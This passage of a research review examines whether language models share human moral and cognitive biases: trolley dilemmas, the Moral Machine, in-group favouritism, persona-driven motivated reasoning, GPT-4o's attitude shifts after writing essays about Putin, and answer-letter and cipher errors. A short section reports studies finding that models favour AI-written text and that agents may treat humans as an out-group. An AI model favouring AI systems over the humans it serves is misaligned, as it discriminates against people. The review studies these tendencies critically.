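Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly support impartial beneficence and strongly reject instrumental harm. This combination matched neither the laypeople nor professional philosophers of any school. But the support for impartial beneficence came mainly from the smaller models. GPT-4 scored almost the same as the laypeople on it, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower.

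The rejection of instrumental harm was more general. Of the 11 models that responded consistently to statements endorsing such harm, only Yi 6B agreed with them more than laypeople did. The result also held for nine open models on 90 new statements, which GPT-4 wrote and three experts in utilitarianism reviewed.

This fits the models' reluctance to push the man off the bridge, but doesn't show that they inherited it from human text. All 15 models had received instruction or chat tuning, which often discourages approval of violence. A base model that rejected instrumental harm as strongly would be better evidence that the attitude came from ordinary writing.

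The low scores also contrast with the "yes" answers on the trolley problem. GPT-4 averaged 2.04 across the four statements about instrumental harm, while the later GPT-4o almost always accepted pulling the lever once the wording changed. One of the four statements says that innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall, which nearly describes pulling the lever. Models may reject a principle in general while accepting an example of it, as people often do, but the average does not show how GPT-4 answered that statement.

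### Whom a self-driving car should save

The Moral Machine website varies many more features of a dilemma. Visitors decide whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save, choosing between groups that differ in features such as number, age or sex. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) compared the website's results with the choices of 52 models, the newest from 2024. Each model chose "Case 1" or "Case 2" in 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios.

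For each of nine features, they calculated a preference score, averaged over the other details of the scenarios:

score = P(saved, with the feature) − P(saved, with the alternative).

People score about +0.6 for saving humans rather than pets, which means that humans are 60 percentage points more likely to survive. The overall distance between a model and people is

d = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²],

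where mᵢ is the model's score for a feature and hᵢ the human score.

The January 2024 version of GPT-4 was closest to people, with a distance of 0.6. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer. Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, and most of the smaller ones were above 1. Newer models were not consistently closer. GPT-4o and o1, for example, had distances of 0.9 to 1.0.

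Many models had the same preferences as people, but stronger ones. GPT-4 scored above +0.9 both for saving humans over pets and for saving larger groups. People score about +0.6 on both. GPT-4 also favoured women by 0.4, compared with 0.1 in people.

The order of the options may have distorted some of these results. Oh and Demberg examined the program that Takemoto used to write scenarios for an earlier study of four models. In its scenarios, choosing Case 1 saved the larger group 6,256 times and the smaller group 2,086 times. It also usually saved pets instead of humans. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore seem to prefer larger groups and pets, and one that always chose Case 2 would seem to have the opposite preferences, with scores of about 0.5 in each direction.

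bin Ahmad and Takemoto followed the earlier method, so their study may have the same problem. The 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models look like an example. They scored −0.4 for saving larger groups and +0.6 for saving humans, which is close to what a constant choice of Case 2 would produce. GPT-4's scores could not have come from such a habit, because choosing the same case every time would have pushed the two scores in opposite directions.

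Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested whether models kept their answers when the format changed. They used about 1,000 pairs of cases for each feature, with nothing else different between the two cases. For each pair, they compared a model's original answer with its answers to two reformatted prompts and counted a change unless all three agreed. A model that guessed at random would have a change rate of 75 percent. The most consistent model in this test was Llama 3.1 70B:

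| Difference between the two cases | Average share of answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
| Larger or smaller group | 22% |
| Higher or lower social status | 45% |
| Fit or less fit | 59% |
| Young or old | 59% |
| Female or male | 70% |

Llama 3.1 70B's answers about sex were barely more consistent than guesses. Its preferences for humans and larger groups were much more stable, but when "Case 2" appeared before "Case 1", the change rate rose to 54 percent for humans or pets and 73 percent for group size. Most of the other formats did not produce such high rates.

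Two conclusions still hold for the larger models, which generally prefer to save more people and prefer to save humans over pets. Most moral theories would recommend the same choices, so a model could make them without having inherited a human bias. The human preference for saving the young is more distinctive, with a score of about +0.5. GPT-4o models scored only about +0.2 on age, GPT-3.5 models scored close to zero, and Llama 3.1 70B often changed its answer. The models therefore resemble people less closely and less reliably on the more contested preferences.

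### Side effects, luck and rules

Subtler human patterns can be a better test, because a model is less likely to reproduce them by following a general moral principle. In a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a company chairman approves a programme to raise profits. He knows it will also harm the environment and says he doesn't care. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme helps the environment instead, and he is just as indifferent, most people say he did not help it intentionally. This difference is called the side-effect effect.

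Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave this story and seven other experiments to GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 Chat 70B. In Knobe's original study, 82 percent of people called the harm intentional and 23 percent called the help intentional. For GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1, the figures were 100 and 0 percent. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

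The match in direction is striking because the chairman knows the same things and has the same attitude in both versions, so a purely factual notion of intention gives no reason to judge the two versions differently. But the story is famous, and a model that always gave the most common human answer would produce exactly these figures.

Almeida and colleagues found that models often exaggerated human effects, partly because their answers varied less. GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time in six of nine stories about deception, whereas at least 10 percent of people disagreed with the usual verdict in each one. Some of this difference is expected, because asking one model a question 100 times is more like asking one person repeatedly than asking 100 people. The lack of variation therefore doesn't by itself show that the model holds a more extreme view.

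The models also resembled people in judging others by their luck. If two equally drunk people drive home and only one hits a pedestrian, people tend to judge that driver more harshly and to think an accident was more likely from the start. All these differences shrink when people see both outcomes together, although the differences in blame and punishment remain larger than the rest. GPT-4 behaved similarly, but its effects were larger than people's when it saw only one outcome. When it saw both, its judgments of probability, recklessness and negligence no longer differed reliably between the drivers. Llama 2's effects instead grew for most questions when it saw both outcomes.

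Models may also differ from people in how they assign causes. People tend to see someone who broke a rule as more of a cause of an outcome than someone who contributed to it while following the rules. One explanation is that people more readily imagine what would have happened without the violation. *MoCa* (2023), by Nie and colleagues, measures how closely models agree with people on causal and moral judgments. Almeida and colleagues cite it as evidence that models respond differently from people to stories that call for these judgments, and that models with similar designs can have very different intuitions.

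A study of legal rules shows that closely matching answers can hide a difference of this kind. In each story, someone might break a rule's wording, defeat its purpose, or do both. The purpose was morally good in some versions and bad in others. People were much more likely to say someone had broken the rule if the action defeated a good purpose than if it defeated a bad one, and all four models showed the same pattern. Across the stories, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.92.

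Almeida and colleagues then controlled for how wrong each respondent considered the person's conduct. This removed the extra effect of defeating a good purpose among people, which suggests that their disapproval of the conduct had influenced how they read the rule. The effect remained in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, so although the two models had reached verdicts similar to people's, those verdicts did not depend on moral disapproval in the same way.

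## In-group favouritism and identity-driven motivated reasoning

In-group favouritism is the tendency to treat one's own group better than others. Psychologists have produced it even in groups based on trivial differences, such as whether people prefer Klee's paintings or Kandinsky's. In motivated reasoning, people judge evidence partly by whether it leads to a conclusion they welcome, such as one that suits their identity. In one American experiment, people agreed more with their party about an energy law when they expected to have to justify their party affiliation.

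Both biases require identifying with a group, and it isn't obvious that a language model does. A model might favour a group of its own, such as AI systems in general or its developer's products. It might also speak as a member of someone else's group, since users can assign it a persona (a character to answer as) and much of its training text is written by people who say "we". Favouring its own group would suggest that the model has an identity to defend, while favouring a persona's group may only show that it can predict what such a person would say.

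### Sentences that begin with "We are" and "They are"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are". A little over half were base models. Each model produced 1,000 sentences of each kind, and a separate program classed them as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers then compared odds, where the odds of something with probability p are p / (1 − p):

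in-group solidarity = odds that a "We are" sentence is positive / odds that a "They are" sentence is positive

out-group hostility = odds that a "They are" sentence is negative / odds that a "We are" sentence is negative.

A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 40 percent of a model's "They are" sentences are positive, a solidarity ratio of 1.93 means that about 56 percent of its "We are" sentences are positive. Hu and colleagues adjusted the ratios for sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

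| Source of the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models completing the bare phrase | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| Web text by people | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models before partisan training | 1.86 | 1.83 |
| The same models after partisan training | 4.61 | 6.50 |
| Models in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

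Of the 56 models that could complete the bare phrase, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. On average, the models scored higher than the human text on both measures. Individually, though, 44 models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average on solidarity, and 42 on hostility. Larger models showed no more solidarity than smaller ones and only very slightly more hostility.

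The human sentences came from four collections of web text of the kind developers use for training, so they measure how people write rather than how people feel about other groups. Businesses and clubs describe themselves favourably on their websites, which would make "We are" sentences more positive even if nobody disliked outsiders.

The models' own sentences also suggest that they have no single group they consistently favour, because the "we" is a different speaker each time. A GPT-2 model wrote as a group of talented young people on their way to the next level, and a small BLOOM model apologised for an inconvenience, apparently on behalf of a company. A commentary in the same journal, *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, argues that language models are likely to absorb the biases in their training text. That is a fair reading of these results, but the models write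 as members of many groups, including some that would see each other as outsiders.

The tuned models generally had smaller biases, but Hu and colleagues had to test most of them differently. Assistants tend to repeat themselves when simply asked to finish a sentence, so the researchers put a random sentence from the web before the request. Of the few models that could handle both kinds of prompt, one showed less solidarity and hostility with the longer prompt, and another showed more of both. Instruction-tuned models showed less hostility than related models without that tuning, but no less solidarity. Preference-tuned models showed less of both, but unlike their base models, they had received the longer prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

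The pattern also appears in Chinese. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) reports that ten Chinese models were generally more positive after "we" than after "they", though the difference was often smaller after instruction tuning. The published version (2026) adds that tuning did less to remove differences in toxic language. Written Chinese has a feminine form of "they", and several models produced more toxic text after it than after the default form.

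Hu and colleagues also found the bias in the models' sentences in two public collections of conversations between people and chatbots. Users were considerably more hostile than the models, so some of the models' hostility could be a response to what users had written.

### How partisan text changes the favoured group

Comparing finished models can't show that training text causes the bias, so Hu and colleagues further trained models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on Twitter posts by American Republicans or Democrats. As the table shows, both biases grew sharply, and hostility grew more. The smallest GPT-2 model completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican posts. After training on Democratic posts, it compared the people it was describing to "Trump supporters" and called them despicable.

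The researchers then trained the smallest GPT-2 on filtered versions of the posts. Removing half of the positive sentences about "us", half of the negative sentences about "them", or half of both made little difference. Removing all of either kind reduced the biases further. Removing all of both reduced the biases to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, and solidarity almost disappeared.

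This is direct evidence, which most of the experiments in earlier sections lack, that training text can produce the pattern. But the sentences the filter removed were much like those the test counts. A model that has seen no praise of "us" in its latest training will write less of it, as the text-regularity explanation predicts. The experiment does not show whether partisan training would also affect decisions, such as how a model divides money between two groups.

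More recent studies have begun to examine decisions by agents, which are language models that act over several steps and often interact with other models. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) considers the stakes, the norms agents observe and their reputations as reasons for favouritism. It also cites a study from the same year reporting that agents, like humans, favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, such as the Klee and Kandinsky ones. If reputation or the behaviour of others explains the favouritism, an agent could favour its group without any attachment to it, because doing so would be sensible in that setting.

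### Exaggerating both parties

A model that speaks for a group needs some picture of what the group believes, and that picture can be inaccurate. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared models' descriptions of American parties with survey answers from the parties' supporters. For example, Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves on a scale from 1 (a government health insurance plan) to 7 (private insurance). Six models then placed each party on the same scale, as some survey respondents had also done.

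The models tended to put Republicans too high and Democrats too low, and they overshot by more than people did. Jeoung and colleagues measure the exaggeration with a number γ:

predicted Republican position = R + γ(R − D),

where R and D are the average positions that Republicans and Democrats gave for themselves. If γ is zero, the prediction is accurate. If it is 1, the prediction overshoots by the whole distance between the parties. Suppose that Democrats average 3.0 and Republicans 4.5. The table shows where each respondent would place the Republicans, given its average γ over ten political questions.

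| Respondent | Average γ | Predicted position if R = 4.5 and D = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 5.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 5.8 |
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini | 1.66 | 7.0 |

Results varied widely between questions, so the ranking of the models by their averages is uncertain. The measure is also flawed because it compares supporters' descriptions of themselves with the models' descriptions of the party. A party's official position may be more extreme than its average supporter's, in which case some of the overshoot is accurate. This can't explain why most models overshot more than people did, since people answered the same question about the parties.

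Jeoung and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to the representativeness heuristic, a rule of thumb that Tversky and Kahneman described. A trait seems typical of a group if it is much more common there than elsewhere, even if most members lack it. Red hair seems typically Irish because about 10 percent of people of Irish descent have it, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide. A model could acquire the same distortion from text, because people who write about two parties mostly write about their disagreements.

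Prompts that reduce this error in people also reduced it in some of the models. On a measure of how far a model overstates the answers that most distinguish one party from the other, GPT-4's score fell from 115 to 33 when it had to give reasons, and to 27 after a warning about the heuristic. But the warning raised Llama 3 8B's score from 11 to 17.

The models portrayed both parties as more extreme than they are, so the exaggeration is not evidence of bias towards either. But it complicates experiments with political personas, because a model answering as a Republican may caricature Republican views and so appear more partisan than real Republicans.

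### Motivated reasoning with and without a persona

In *Persona-assigned large language models exhibit human-like motivated reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) gave models political and demographic personas, then had them judge headlines and scientific evidence. They concluded that the personas led the models to reason as partisans do. This finding describes how models behave when assigned an identity. The models had no stake in the answers before they were given a persona, and a different persona would have given them the opposite stake.

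A persona can also lower a model's accuracy without motivated reasoning. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) tested models including ChatGPT-3.5 on a range of reasoning problems. When a model answered as a physically disabled person, its score was 33 percent lower on average than when it answered as an able-bodied person. Physically disabled people have no reason to want wrong answers to such problems. The lower score reflects a false assumption about what they can do. Likewise, a model that misjudges evidence when given a political persona might be following a stereotype of how Republicans or Democrats reason, rather than favouring evidence that suits them.

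A researcher could distinguish motivated reasoning from a stereotype of poor reasoning by comparing how accurately a model with a persona judges evidence for and against the persona's side. The stereotype would lower accuracy on both kinds of evidence, while motivated reasoning would lower it mainly on the unwelcome kind. But a model could also show the second pattern by imitating a more detailed stereotype, in which partisans reject what they don't like. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) examines the conflict between facts and group loyalty in agents with personas, and cites earlier work that traces persistent bias against out-groups to the social identities that models adopt.

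Models without a persona behave differently. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used ten models to repeat four American experiments on political opinion that had involved 8,558 people. The original researchers had tried to make people reason towards either their party's position or an accurate one. For example, they told some participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation, and others that the parties were deeply divided on the issue.

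Pate and colleagues measured how well each model's average answers followed people's across the conditions of an experiment, using a correlation called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties, it takes every pair of conditions and calculates

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A model that ranked the conditions exactly as people did would score 1, and one with no relation to people would score about 0. Only three models gave enough answers in all four experiments:

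| Topic of the experiment | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy law | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fracking and carbon nanotubes | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Oil drilling and immigration | −0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Tax cuts and education | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

No model matched people closely or consistently. Pate and colleagues conclude that models without personas do not show humanlike motivated reasoning. But the correlations don't measure motivation alone. The experiments also varied the arguments and the scientific information, so a model could score low because it responded to those differently than people did. It is also unclear how an instruction to justify one's party affiliation should affect a model that has no party. Where people's results differed by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, reasoning that most models lean left.

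They also gave some models demographic personas that reflected the original sample, but only in the experiment on fracking and nanotubes. The answers still didn't follow the human pattern. This is in some tension with the conclusion of Dash and colleagues, although the tasks differ. Whether a headline is true has a correct answer, while support for fracking is a matter of opinion. Demographic facts may also be a weaker cue than a stated political identity.

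In two of the experiments, people and models also rated the strength of arguments for and against a policy. People's opinions followed these ratings closely, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.90 across conditions. The most consistent model on both, o3-mini, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.66. Pate and colleagues treat the gap as a weakness in the models. But people who rate an argument as strong because they like its conclusion will also produce a high correlation, so part of the gap may come from a human bias that the models lack.

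Refusals make the results harder to interpret. In all four experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 left too many questions unanswered to allow a comparison. In the experiment on the energy law, the motivational instructions affected how often Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Claude models answered. Identity cues can therefore change how often a model answers without changing its opinions, probably because they make a question look politically sensitive.

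### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Persona studies assign the model an identity. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) instead looked for something more like a self in GPT-4o, using a classic experiment on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. People who agree to write an essay against their own view often move towards the essay's position. The change is much larger when they believe they chose to write it, because people who were ordered to write it can blame the order.

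Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about a topic in statistics. GPT-4o then rated Putin on four questions, such as how good a leader he is. The researchers described the rating as an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. In the first study, with 150 conversations, the ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 3.8 standard deviations, far more than in comparable experiments with people.

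The second study, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o was offered a choice of essay. In half the conversations, the researchers told it which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
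| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Compared with the control essays, a positive essay raised the rating by 0.95 without a choice and 1.24 with one. A negative essay lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and 1.09 with one. The apparent choice increased both shifts by about a third. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written better essays when it could choose, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate them. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect.

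Lehr and colleagues considered a simpler explanation for the first study, that praise of Putin earlier in a conversation makes further praise more likely. The model's large shifts when it had no choice about the essay fit this explanation, since people given no choice usually change their minds little. Lehr and colleagues argue that it can't explain the effect of choice, because the essay is in the conversation whether or not the model had a choice. They think the result points to a functional counterpart of a human self, at least as a point of reference, but they leave open how closely the mechanism resembles the human one.

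But the text before the ratings also includes the offer of a choice. In ordinary writing, someone who praises Putin voluntarily is more likely to admire him than someone who does it under orders. A system that predicts what the essay's writer would say next should therefore predict a more favourable rating after a free choice. This sensible inference would produce the effect even if the system felt no discomfort and had no self to protect.

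The negative essays are also hard to explain strictly by dissonance, because an essay causes dissonance only if it conflicts with what the writer already thinks. A writer with moderate views might find both essays too extreme, but if GPT-4o already disapproved of Putin, a negative essay should not have caused dissonance. Other theories of human consistency avoid this problem. Self-perception theory, for example, holds that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, which is close to the inference about a speaker.

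Researchers could test this reading by describing a stranger who wrote the same essay, either by choice or under orders, and asking GPT-4o to predict the stranger's rating of Putin. If choice affected these predictions about as much as it affected GPT-4o's own ratings, explaining the original result would not require GPT-4o to have a self. Writing an essay also doesn't change the model's parameters, so the attitude shift that Lehr and colleagues found wouldn't carry over to the next user's conversation.

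### Blame for machines and a taste for their writing

If language models have an in-group, it could plausibly include other machines. People tend to judge machines more harshly than other people for the same harm. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 2023 to test whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also judge driverless cars more harshly than human drivers.

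In Chu and colleagues' first study, a car with shared control kills a pedestrian, and either the human driver or the automated system is at fault. Chinese participants in an earlier experiment had blamed the automated system more. GPT-4 did too, while GPT-3.5 made no reliable distinction. To rule out memorised answers, Chu and colleagues wrote a new story in which a supermarket's delivery vehicle swerves to avoid another car and kills a pedestrian. They collected answers from 259 people and from the models in the same month, with blame rated from 1 to 10.

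| Story | Respondent | Blame for human driver | Blame for machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier story | People | 7.42 | 7.92 |
| Earlier story | GPT-4 | 8.30 | 9.01 |
| New story | People | 5.24 | 6.73 |
| New story | GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 |
| New story | GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 |

On the new story, GPT-4's difference was 2.9 points, about twice as large as people's. However, these two studies measured blame for the automated system and its manufacturer together. A company that sells a defective product may deserve more blame than an unlucky driver, so the difference could reflect a view about companies, in people as well as in GPT-4.

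In a separate study with four accident stories, the questions were about the driverless car by itself. GPT-4 rated its actions as slightly more harmful and less morally right than a human driver's, as Americans had done. But the Americans had also rated the car's actions as more intentional and the car as more responsible. GPT-4 rated the car's actions as less intentional overall, and in two of the stories it held the car less responsible. Its explanations often mentioned that cars follow programmed algorithms and have no intentions. Chu and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that GPT-4 may reach similar verdicts by a different route. The mismatch also makes it less likely that GPT-4 simply copied human answers, at least for these questions.

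GPT-4 judged the cars from the position of a human observer, as nearly everyone who has written about car accidents does, and did not defend them. This is only weak evidence against loyalty to AI systems, because a language model might not treat a car as a member of its own group. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models tend to favour AI.

The best-known evidence that models prefer AI concerns writing. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between items based on their descriptions, one written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the item with the GPT description, for both consumer products and academic papers. Laurito and colleagues also collected people's choices for comparison, since the GPT descriptions might simply be better. They warn that AI systems with economic power could discriminate against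 humans in general.

Such discrimination could do harm even if the models have no sense of belonging to a group. Models learn from similar text and go through similar tuning, so they may share a preference for a certain style and choose texts written in it. Group loyalty would require more, such as favouring a text because an AI wrote it.

A model loyal to itself would prefer its own writing more strongly than other models prefer the same text. This extra preference is called an own-model premium. If GPT-4 chose its own descriptions 80 percent of the time and other models chose them equally often, the figure would reflect the appeal of the writing rather than loyalty. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses the results of Laurito and colleagues by who wrote each text and who chose it, and finds no detectable premium, though a small one could have been missed. Studies of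 other tasks have come to different conclusions. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported that models recognise and favour their own output when they act as evaluators, and *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) makes a stronger claim.

A more direct test would randomly label the same texts "written by a person" or "written by an AI". If models favoured the texts labelled as AI-written, that would suggest loyalty to AI rather than a shared taste in style, which the labels would not affect. *When agents see humans as the outgroup*, a 2026 study cited in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, describes a label-like bias that depends on what the agents believe. But a belief about who is human can come from the prompt, so even a bias that followed the labels could be part of a role that the prompt had set up.

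## Biases that people do not show

Nearly every test so far started from something people do and checked whether models do it too. Large errors that models make but people never do are equally important evidence. If language models shared human ways of judging, they should also share the limits of human judgment and rarely make such errors. Each one therefore counts against the claim that models judge as people do, just as a peculiar error shared with people supports it.

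Tests borrowed from psychology are poor at finding these errors, because psychologists designed them to catch human mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) recommended studying a system by starting from the problem it developed to solve. Biologists reason this way about Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and so should have good spatial memories. The birds do better on memory tests than scrub jays, which depend less on buried food. Language models developed to predict text, so McCoy and colleagues expected a model's accuracy to depend on how probable the text was, even in tasks where probability should make no difference. They would ask how far a model resembles a person only after describing it in its own terms.

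### A preference for one letter

Many tests ask a model to choose among options marked A to D. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) gave 20 models such questions with all the correct answers moved to a single letter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
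|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-Instruct 40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA 30B appeared to know more than GPT-3.5 Turbo when every answer was A, and far less when every answer was D.

A model might prefer an option because of its letter or its place in the list. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be C, and in another test removed them, so that the model had to write out its chosen option. They measured the imbalance by the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the four letters. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this was 5.5 in the usual format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters, so its preference was mostly for the letter. Some other models also favoured certain positions, but irregularly. Asking GPT-3.5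 Turbo to think step by step, or telling it that the options were in random order, made little difference.

Zheng and colleagues describe the effect with a formula:

P(choosing a letter) = (preference for the letter) × (belief that its option is right) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a model's preferences for A to D are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that it gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. It chooses the correct option 57 percent of the time when that option is A, but only 18 percent of the time when it is D. If the model were 90 percent sure of the correct option, it would still choose it 75 percent of the time at D. The letter matters most when the model is unsure.

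*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that order also affects people, who tend to favour options near the top of a list in written surveys. The models did not all favour the same position. LLaMA 30B favoured A, Falcon-Instruct favoured D and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C. Even models of different sizes trained on the same text had different favourites, so it is unlikely that they simply copied a habit from that text.

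The difference in size is harder to estimate, because no people took the rearranged exams. The closest comparison comes from the Reddit dilemmas, where the gap between "yes" and "no" was at least twice as large in the models as in people.

Newer models still show some of these biases. In Huang's experiment, the order of the answers affected both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

A preference for a particular answer letter is clearly not a human bias, but it is weak evidence about a model's judgment. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 66.7 percent without letters and 67.2 percent with them, so its accuracy was about the same either way. Such a preference can lower a model's score even when the model has the information needed to answer correctly.

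### Answers that sound probable

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps for any message. But when McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages encoded with a shift of 13, it correctly decoded 51 percent of those whose answer was a probable sentence and 13 percent of those whose answer was an improbable string of words.

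The same pattern appeared in other mechanical tasks, including one where GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

| Model and task | Correct when the answer was probable | Correct when it was improbable |
|---|---|---|
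| GPT-4, decoding the cipher | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-4, decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| GPT-4, reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-4, swapping articles | 83% | 2% |
| o1-preview, decoding the cipher | 92% | 47% |

Bayes' rule explains how this can happen:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(answer) × P(coded message | answer).

For a perfect decoder, the last factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so it doesn't matter how probable the answer is as a sentence. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some weight to near misses, so it can choose a wrong answer that is a more natural sentence. When the correct answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 replaced "owl" with "own". GPT-4 did very poorly with a shift of ten, which is rare in web text, and answered one message with the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

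GPT-4 correctly counted a list of 30 letters, but it also answered 30 for a list of 29. Across lists of up to 100 items, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the number is in web text than with how large it is.

McCoy and colleagues did not test people, but they suspected that people have most of the same tendencies in a weaker form. For instance, many people who read that a mother gave the candle the daughter understand that the daughter received the candle. A person decoding the cipher might well write "own" too. But it's harder to imagine a person who can decode ordinary sentences with a pencil and yet fails on most strings of unrelated words. So people probably have these tendencies too, but much more weakly than the models do.

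This mechanism could also produce errors that look human, such as the belief bias that Lampinen and colleagues found in logic tests. If so, the same tendency would cause both that bias and the errors on ciphers that people don't make, and anyone who saw only the logic tests would overestimate how similar models are to people.

Reasoning models are less sensitive than older models to how common a task is. Older models were much better at forming an acronym from the first letters of a list of words than from the second letters, while o1-preview scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters. It was still better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse when they all began with the same letter, and it used more tokens to reach improbable answers.

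There is less evidence about later models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Prabhakar and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well with the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse with others. It also reports that its own prompting method helped most with the less common shifts. A current assistant could avoid the problem by writing and running a short program, but it might still be biased towards probable answers on tasks where a program can't help.

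### Spelling mistakes that change opinions

The wording of a survey question can shift people's answers in several known ways. For example, people are more likely to endorse a statement after "Wouldn't you agree", and less willing to forbid something than to say it should not be allowed. Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families for five such effects, using questions from surveys of Americans and asking each question 50 times. As a control, they also misspelled the questions in three ways that do not change people's answers. One misspelled question began "Ovearll, do you tihnk sicence has made life eaiser".

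No model's answers shifted in the human direction on all five effects, and every model's answers changed significantly in response to some of the misspellings. The base version of Llama 2 70B behaved most like people, but misspellings still changed its answers in the tests for three of the five effects. Leading questions shifted GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers slightly in the human direction, but one kind of misspelling shifted its answers to the same group of questions about five times as far the other way.

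Preference tuning made the Llama 2 models less like people in two ways. The chat models reacted less than their base models to changes that affect people, such as leading questions. They usually reacted more to misspellings, with effects 81 percent larger on average.

One of the five comparisons may be wrong. To test for a preference for the top of a list, Tjuatja and colleagues reversed the options. Their printed formula appears to subtract the number of times a model chose an option at the top from the number of times it chose the same option at the bottom. A humanlike preference for the top would then give a negative score, but they treat positive scores as humanlike. If they used the formula as printed, some models that seem to reverse this effect share it. The results on misspellings don't depend on this formula.

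A model's changes of opinion may be related to its preferences among answer letters, though they seem more serious. The model receives a scrambled word as an unfamiliar series of tokens, so it may be less sure what the question means. By Zheng and colleagues' formula, its letter preferences would then have more influence on its answer. The misspellings made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose A less often on the questions about leading wording, and it also chose A slightly too rarely in the exams. Repeating the survey without answer letters would test this explanation.

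People are harder to sway when they are sure of an opinion, but in seven of the nine models, Tjuatja and colleagues found no relation between a model's uncertainty and the size of its shift. Huang's model of the yes–no bias, which covers systems from 2025 and 2026, implies that the answer word matters most in close cases. Newer models may therefore be more like people in this respect, although the two studies examined different effects.

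### Irrational answers of another kind

On the classic reasoning problems, models also make errors that do not match a known human bias. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave each of 12 problems ten times to seven models from 2023. The table sorts the answers of five of the models.

| Model | Correct | Known human bias | Any other error | No answer |
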